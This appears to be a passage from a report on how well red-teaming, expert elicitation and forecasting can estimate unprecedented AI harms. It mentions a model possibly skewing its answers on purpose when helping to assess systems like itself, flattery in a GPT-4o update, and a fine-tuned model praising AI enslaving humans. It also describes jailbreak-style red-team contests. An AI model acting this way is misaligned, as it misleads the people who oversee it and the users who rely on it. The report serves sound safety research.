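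Finally, the developer decides what to change. It might retrain the model, add a filter or restrict a feature, and then test again. It doesn't have to fix everything, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that much of the benefit comes from knowing about possible failures before release. Findings can also become permanent tests. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise with Singapore's government that covered nine countries and languages and produced data for new benchmarks.

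### Listed harms and open-ended search

In 2023, DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming exercise on eight leading chatbots. ITPro Today reports that 2,244 contestants made 2,702 submissions. They held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Contestants found it rather hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods.

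The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, on subjects such as political misinformation, demographic bias and chatbots claiming to be sentient. The exercise therefore tested how easily the chatbots would fail in ways someone had already described. A much larger contest in 2025 had the same limit. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The $171,800 in prizes was for those 44 behaviours, so contestants had little reason to pursue any others they noticed.

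Listed tasks can also be very narrow. In a 2024 pilot with the U.S. standards institute NIST, 457 people tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. If a participant had noticed the meal planner telling one family member about another's diagnosis, they would have found a serious failure that the organisers hadn't asked about.

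An open-ended exercise asks testers to report anything that seems wrong. OpenAI came close in August 2025, when it invited the public to test its model gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reports that participants could submit up to five previously undetected problems, each with a reproducible report. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people took part and that the organisers ranked over 600 entries. But OpenAI also supplied "topics of interest", including deception. A new way to make a model lie is a useful finding, but it is an example of a harm that was already known.

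Standard safety benchmarks rarely address entirely unforeseen behaviour. A 2026 review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found only two that did.

### How the instructions change the results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single field and listed its risks. Their length ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some never said what would count as harmful, while others defined each category of harm. Two exercises that looked for the same harm in the same model could therefore have given testers almost completely different instructions.

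The researchers then ran an experiment with an AI model as the tester. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy), at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest added one particular method. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The tester wrote 100 prompts for each set and tried each one on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every answer out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

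| What differed in the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of a more detailed description depended on the subject. For loss of autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest description to 15.3% with the narrowest. For psychological harm, the narrowest description did best, at 22.7%. So organisers can't assume that a more precise request will uncover more failures.

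Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the instructions and the model under test affected the success rate. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a leading commercial model as the tester and then as the target.

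The results on examples and definitions are the least secure. Rewriting the five original texts never added or removed examples, so the comparison is between the few texts that had them and the few that didn't, which also differed in many other ways. Even the finding that short instructions did better than long ones is tentative, because it depends on adjusting for the other differences.

For never-seen events, the measure of success matters more than any of this. The measure counts how often attempts worked, not how many kinds of failure they revealed, so instructions that produced the same failure a hundred times would score far higher than instructions that produced five new kinds once each. Feffer and colleagues correctly conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms it didn't test for, but this follows from how such exercises work and would be true even if the wording had made no difference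 to the success rates.

### What the testers are exploring

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of red-teaming prompts. Twenty saw the work as exploration, and two saw it as detecting content already labelled as harmful. One of the twenty called the set of possible prompts "a giant space" that nobody could ever cover.

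That is mostly a search for prompts rather than for unknown failures. The explorers judged their work by how often the prompts succeeded, how much of the space they covered and how varied they were, but many very different prompts can all lead to the same familiar harm. Ten of the 22 also used existing datasets, and so relied on earlier decisions about what to count as harmful.

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single messages, each with a single reply. Such a test can't detect a problem that builds up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging someone's delusion. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three worked in industry, so testing inside AI companies may be different.

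### When testers find nothing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when red-teamers fail to find a risk, the risk is not necessarily low, particularly if they had little time or access. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of a certain kind of prompt, and a test of 520 such prompts produces no harmful answers. The chance of this result is 0.5% (0.99<sup>520</sup>) at the higher rate and 7.4% (0.995<sup>520</sup>) at the lower one. The result therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of the same result are 59% and 77%. The factor is then only 1.3, so the test is very weak evidence about which rate is right.

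Similar prompts weaken the evidence further. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 variations on one idea, and results within a group have a correlation of just 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts, by a standard correction.

Skilled testers use each answer to decide what to try next. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred prompts this way has run one trial, not a hundred. One trial can still be informative. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5, so a campaign's success rate against unsafe models means little without its success rate against acceptable ones.

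A developer can learn the 90% figure only by running the same campaign on models known to have the problem. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. The figure can't be measured for a failure nobody has described, because nobody can identify a model that has it. A developer could plant an odd flaw in a copy of its model and count how many testers find it without a hint. This would be a fairer test of open-ended search, although someone would still have to think of the flaw first.

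### Software testing as species discovery

Software engineers faced the same question earlier. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose automated testing tool helps certify the security of medical devices. No rule specified how long the tool had to run without finding anything before a device could pass, so staff decided mostly from experience.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating software testing as ecologists treat a survey of insects. Each test is like a captured insect, and each kind of behaviour by the program is a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests.

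Böhme's main example is a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds enormous numbers of partly random inputs to other software. He ran one called AFL for a week on a library that web browsers use to read images. He treated each route through the library's code as a species, and counted a route that ended in a crash as a separate species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
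| Routes seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Routes seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new route | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated routes still missing | 1,427 | 107 |

AFL found no crashes. Any crash would have been a new species, so after a day the estimated chance of a crash on the next input was at most one in 1.3 million. This estimate is more informative than "no crashes so far" and helps an engineer decide whether another day of testing is worthwhile.

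The last row of the table comes from a different formula, which squares the number of routes seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. Its estimates were much less reliable. By the end of the week, AFL had found 448 more routes than it had after 12 hours, and very few seemed to remain, so the 12-hour estimate was about three times too high. The 24-hour estimate of 107 was about three times too low, because AFL went on to find roughly 300 more. The chance of finding something new on the next test is easier to estimate than the total number of things left to find.

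The same calculation could work for a chatbot. Suppose testers hold 5,000 conversations, chosen at random from the ways people use it, and 25 kinds of failure each turn up exactly once. The chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind of failure is then about 25/5,000, or one in 200.

### Why the estimate fails for most red teams

Red-teamers rarely choose conversations at random. If organisers offer prizes for 21 kinds of failure, testers will concentrate on those. The one-in-200 figure would then apply only to further conversations of the same sort, not to uses that nobody tried.

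The testers' habits can also change the estimate when the model stays the same. If one tester repeats every failure that another posts in a group chat, the estimate drops to zero, as it does when a database stores each incident twice. A rule against duplicates causes the opposite error. If the testers found 80 kinds of failure in all and reported each only once, the estimate would rise to 80/5,000, or 1.6%.

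Good testers learn as they go, which breaks the assumption that future tests will resemble past ones. AFL also adapts, building new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the image library's code. Böhme's method forecast that it would reach 71.7% by fifteen minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Most of the later forecasts were within a percentage point, and in tests on six programs the estimates improved as the data grew. These results are encouraging for fuzzers, which try millions of inputs an hour. But a human team makes far fewer attempts, and one person's new idea could reveal a whole class of failures late in testing.

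The estimate also leaves out failures that the testers can't trigger or don't recognise. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, however long it runs. The flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went unrecognised because, although some testers sensed that something was slightly off, no measurement captured it.

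Finally, testers' prompts differ from those of ordinary users. Kaur compared two well-known sets of red-teaming prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real queries. A failure that is common in ordinary use could therefore be almost absent from the tests. Malicious users' prompts may be more like the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

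An organiser could use a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission, to estimate how often new kinds of failure appear. Skilled testers could meanwhile look wherever they liked, and nobody would try to turn their findings into a rate. The random sample would still miss very rare failures, and sampling could only begin once people were using the system.

### What AI companies have promised

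Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on open-ended search for unknown risks, and none scored more than 10%, the score for a bare mention. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". Most frameworks cover two to four named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

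Scores were generally low, with a median of 18% across all criteria, but few areas scored as low as this one. Some companies did better on spotting new kinds of risk after release, with Meta and Cohere each scoring 50%. Meta planned regular workshops on new threats but didn't specify how often it would hold them.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI scored no more than 10%, yet it ran the public search for undetected flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Anthropic had published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022. But a company can quietly stop a practice it never promised, and it can also remove a promise. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to identify new categories of risk, and conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues scored no longer included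 that effort.

Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, too late for the assessment. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, but they did not score how it deals with unknown risks. In April, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still listed how to systematically identify unprecedented events as an unsolved problem, and gave the unrepresentative record of past incidents as one reason.

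## Structured expert judgement and its track record

Red-teaming and written scenarios rarely supply a probability, so an estimate for a harm that has never happened usually has to come from experts in the field. The 2025 paper *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* argues that early estimates of AI risk must rely heavily on expert judgement because so many of the risks have no precedent. U.S. nuclear regulators already use such judgements for power plants.

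*Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. In an informal discussion, the most senior person might sway the others, and nobody could later reconstruct the reasons for the estimate. Three well-known versions of structured elicitation, Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model, differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether their answers count equally.

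### Estimating in rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the numbers and arguments, including those of the outliers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five U.S. nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

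Anonymity lets an expert who reads a good argument raise an estimate from 2% to 10% without losing face. But experts may also move towards the middle of the group's estimates just because they can see where it is. If the range of estimates narrows from 1–40% to 8–12% over three rounds, the cause could be shared information or conformity, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a version in which the organisers recruit a diverse group, and each member studies the problem alone and gives a private estimate. The members then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards, each member gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these.

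Experts answer every IDEA question with four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. For example, an expert might give a low of 10%, a high of 40%, a best guess of 20%, and 70% confidence in the range. Thinking about both extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts choose different confidence levels, so analysts can stretch every range to the same level before combining them. Stretching the example range proportionally from 70% to 90% confidence gives a range of about 7% to 46%.

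Organisers can test the procedure on events that are due soon, but not on harms that may never happen. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared 76 people's judgements of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef with what later happened.

### Weighting experts by their answers

Organisers of Delphi and IDEA exercises often give every expert's judgement equal weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

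For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with even odds, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins should catch about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The mismatch is measured by the following formula, as given by Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*:

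*T* = 2*N* Σ *s<sub>k</sub>* ln(*s<sub>k</sub>*/*p<sub>k</sub>*)

*N* is the number of seed questions, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of true answers that landed in bin *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share that should have. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

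A second score, called information, is higher for narrower ranges. For one question it is Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*r<sub>k</sub>*), where *r<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the question's scale that bin *k* covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times average information, and analysts can set the weight to zero for anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

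Suppose three engineers answer ten seed questions, with no cut-off:

| Engineer | True answers in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% |
| Ben | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.3% |

Carl gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when only about one should have. Suppose the engineers' answers about a new type of dam imply chances of 20%, 10% and 1% that repairs will cost more than $1 billion. The weighted average is about 16%, compared with an ordinary average of about 10%.

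### Whether the weights help

There is a good case for testing experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and 2015.

It is harder to show that the weights improve the answers that matter, because analysts consult experts mostly about quantities that nobody will observe. Colson and Cooke (2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*) therefore calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Judged by accuracy times information, the weighted combination beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a result would be about 0.1%.

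The improvement came from narrower ranges. The weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their accuracy score on the withheld questions was only about 75% as high. That trade-off may be good for someone budgeting a bridge but is worse for someone worried about a rare disaster, because a narrower range is more likely to leave the disaster out.

Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results. Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the set to 40. Those tests withheld one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke object that this is biased against weighting, because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly, and the weights are then tested on that same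 question. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how large the bias was.

Another criticism is that a handful of seed questions can't measure calibration. If one true answer had fallen just below Ben's high value instead of just above it, his accuracy score would have risen from 0.31 to 0.71 and his weight from 41% to 61%. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

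The answers to seed questions also often share a cause. If all ten questions concern air travel in 2020, the pandemic could make a well-calibrated expert miss every one. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Calleo also estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the example carried as much information as six independent ones, a simple correction would change the weights to 49%, 48% and 3%.

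Good seed questions resemble the question of interest, and there may be none for a novel harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. The panel got 85.85% right with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty, but those seeds came from the same exam as the test questions. An organiser can ask security experts about past cyberattacks, but good answers would not show that they can judge the first attack of a new kind.

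### What 272 experts think about 24 risks

The largest recent use of Delphi for AI had no seed questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk in their own specialities, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

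The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts' average estimate of the chance of reaching that level was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations carried on as they were. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. With practical, affordable precautions, the average estimate was still at least 5% for every risk.

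If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the catastrophes probably share causes and the experts didn't estimate the combined risk. The categories also overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability.

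In 2030 people will be able to check some of these figures against events, but only roughly. They can count deaths and financial losses but may disagree about whether AI caused them, and whether harm to democracy is "civilisation-scale" is a matter of judgement. The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The study is therefore better evidence of which listed risks worry these experts than of how often catastrophes will happen. The 24 risks came from existing lists, and the car experiment suggests that anything missing from those lists got too little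 attention.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

Organisers can ask experts about the steps that lead to a catastrophe instead of asking for its probability directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code, and estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one worked.

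Suppose 200 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the damage rises to about $51 million, because 1.5<sup>4</sup> is about 5. Errors multiply in the same way, so overestimating each quantity by half would also make the total about five times too high.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They described tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of hacking skill, and asked experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI model that could do every task up to a given one. One risk model, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, needed 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers approached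 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA steps, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, led the discussion.

Nine experts could not do this for every attack, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists and supply the other estimates. For the ransomware model, which both the experts and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once these numbers were multiplied together, Claude's estimate of the increase in total damage could differ from the experts' by more than a factor of ten.

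The researchers could also check the answers for consistency. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI help as without it, apparently overlooking the starting figure. Claude sometimes predicted that a model able to do harder tasks would help less than one able to do only easier tasks, although the more capable model was described as able to do both. These checks can expose careless answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

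Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope publishing numbers will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. Yearly cybercrime losses could eventually provide an outside check on the totals. For example, if a model predicted a tenfold increase that never appeared in the loss figures, that would be a reason to revise it.

Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term for routes to harm that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, which amounts to giving those routes no probability.

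### Language models in place of experts

Lorenz and Fritz gave every role in a Delphi study to language models, including the facilitator's. Such a study is cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes. The accuracy of its answers is harder to establish, because a panel is most useful for quantities that nobody can observe.

They tested the panels on something observable, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. The panel saw the results for other agents and estimated a hidden one. With the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98.

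These results are good, but the task was fairly easy in one respect, because the panel could compare the scores of similar agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the test, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three sets. On one set, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. The accuracy tests also used only one round of estimates, so they provide little evidence on whether the Delphi revisions help.

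The panels were less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true rate only 39–80% of the time, depending on the set. Someone who used such a range for worst-case planning would often underprepare.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies by human experts, two on cyber risk and one on rising sea levels. The model panels agreed with the humans on most quantities and diverged most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. The comparison usefully revealed an ambiguous question that had caused one large gap. The gap closed after the researchers clarified the wording. But agreement shows only that the models can stand in for those experts, and both may be wrong about the same things.

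### Disputes about AI risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed such methods. Some of their disagreements were about whom to ask. Experts who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare. Good general forecasters might replace them on some questions, but the participants did not settle whether that would work for highly technical ones.

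Language models are plentiful, but using them to estimate the danger from language models is circular. A capable model might recognise that it was helping to assess systems like itself and deliberately skew its answers. Even a model that doesn't do this may share the blind spots of the systems it is judging, because they were trained on similar data.

Participants also doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is better at writing malware is probably also better at hiding it. Estimating the relationship between every pair could add more uncertainty than it removes.

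Even a detailed model covers only the scenarios that someone chose. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a company compare two precautions, but it doesn't help much with proving that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. The estimates for individual scenarios can also be too high, so the total is reliably a lower bound only if those estimates are good.

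The deepest dispute is about how to validate a model of a catastrophe before the catastrophe happens. The workshop participants discussed testing parts of the model. For example, researchers can run an experiment to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Several models built on different assumptions might also rank the same precaution as more beneficial than another, even when their damage estimates differ widely. This would be useful evidence for choosing between the precautions, unless all the models omit the same route to harm.

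### Forecasts from 2022 that people can now check

Some expert forecasts about AI can already be checked against outcomes. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. They debated each other and had incentives to write persuasive reasons. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

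The specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
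| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four outcomes are not independent tests, because faster progress in language models led to all of them, much as a single pandemic could determine the answers to ten seed questions about travel. Multiplying the four ratios would therefore overstate the evidence for the specialists, favouring them by a factor of about 65.

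The specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the specialists' median was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect rapid change would explain the specialists' results in both fields, so their better record on AI isn't clear evidence of deeper insight.

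Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would do worst when something unprecedented occurred.

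Specialists and superforecasters agreed much less on the tournament's long-run questions, and months of debate barely changed either group's forecasts. In the original results, which the institute released in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were about 3% and 0.4%.

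The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so accuracy on those questions does not help in choosing between these views. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

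### A result that surprised researchers

The tournament's questions covered scores and prices that people already tracked. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, published as *Emergent Misalignment*, came closer to testing whether researchers could foresee a new kind of failure. The team trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The trained model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

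Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Because they saw each result written down, the survey tested whether they would find it plausible. It did not test whether they would have thought of it themselves, which is presumably harder.

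The survey shows that specialists can wrongly judge a behaviour implausible even when a fairly simple experiment could produce it. One surprise can't show how often experts miss new failures, since few teams survey their colleagues about experiments that turn out as everyone predicted.

### From resolved questions to unprecedented harms

A good record on resolved questions is a reason to trust a forecaster on similar ones. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks, because feedback comes slowly and short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tetlock is well placed to judge because he led the project that identified the original superforecasters.

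Forecasts are harder to judge when the probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 3% chance, another gives it 0.3%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000009, both close to a perfect 0, although the first forecaster might want ten times as much spent on prevention. Both can therefore score almost equally well in a tournament of unlikely events, which leaves it unclear who is right.

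By the 3/*n* rule, if about 100 independent events were each forecast at 3% and none happened, that would show 3% was too high. For forecasts of 0.3%, it would take about 1,000 events. The tournament has resolved 38 questions of all kinds, and several of those were not independent because they depended on the same advances in AI.

Resolved questions are more useful for the separate steps of a risk model. An experiment can show within a few months whether experts correctly estimated how much an AI model helps a novice write malware, and the estimates of those who did best could get more weight for the next experiment. Those experts would not necessarily do as well on steps nobody can test, such as how many people would attempt a new kind of attack once it became easy. Because the model multiplies the estimates for each step, a hundredfold error in that number would carry through to the final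 estimate, even if the experts were right about the malware.
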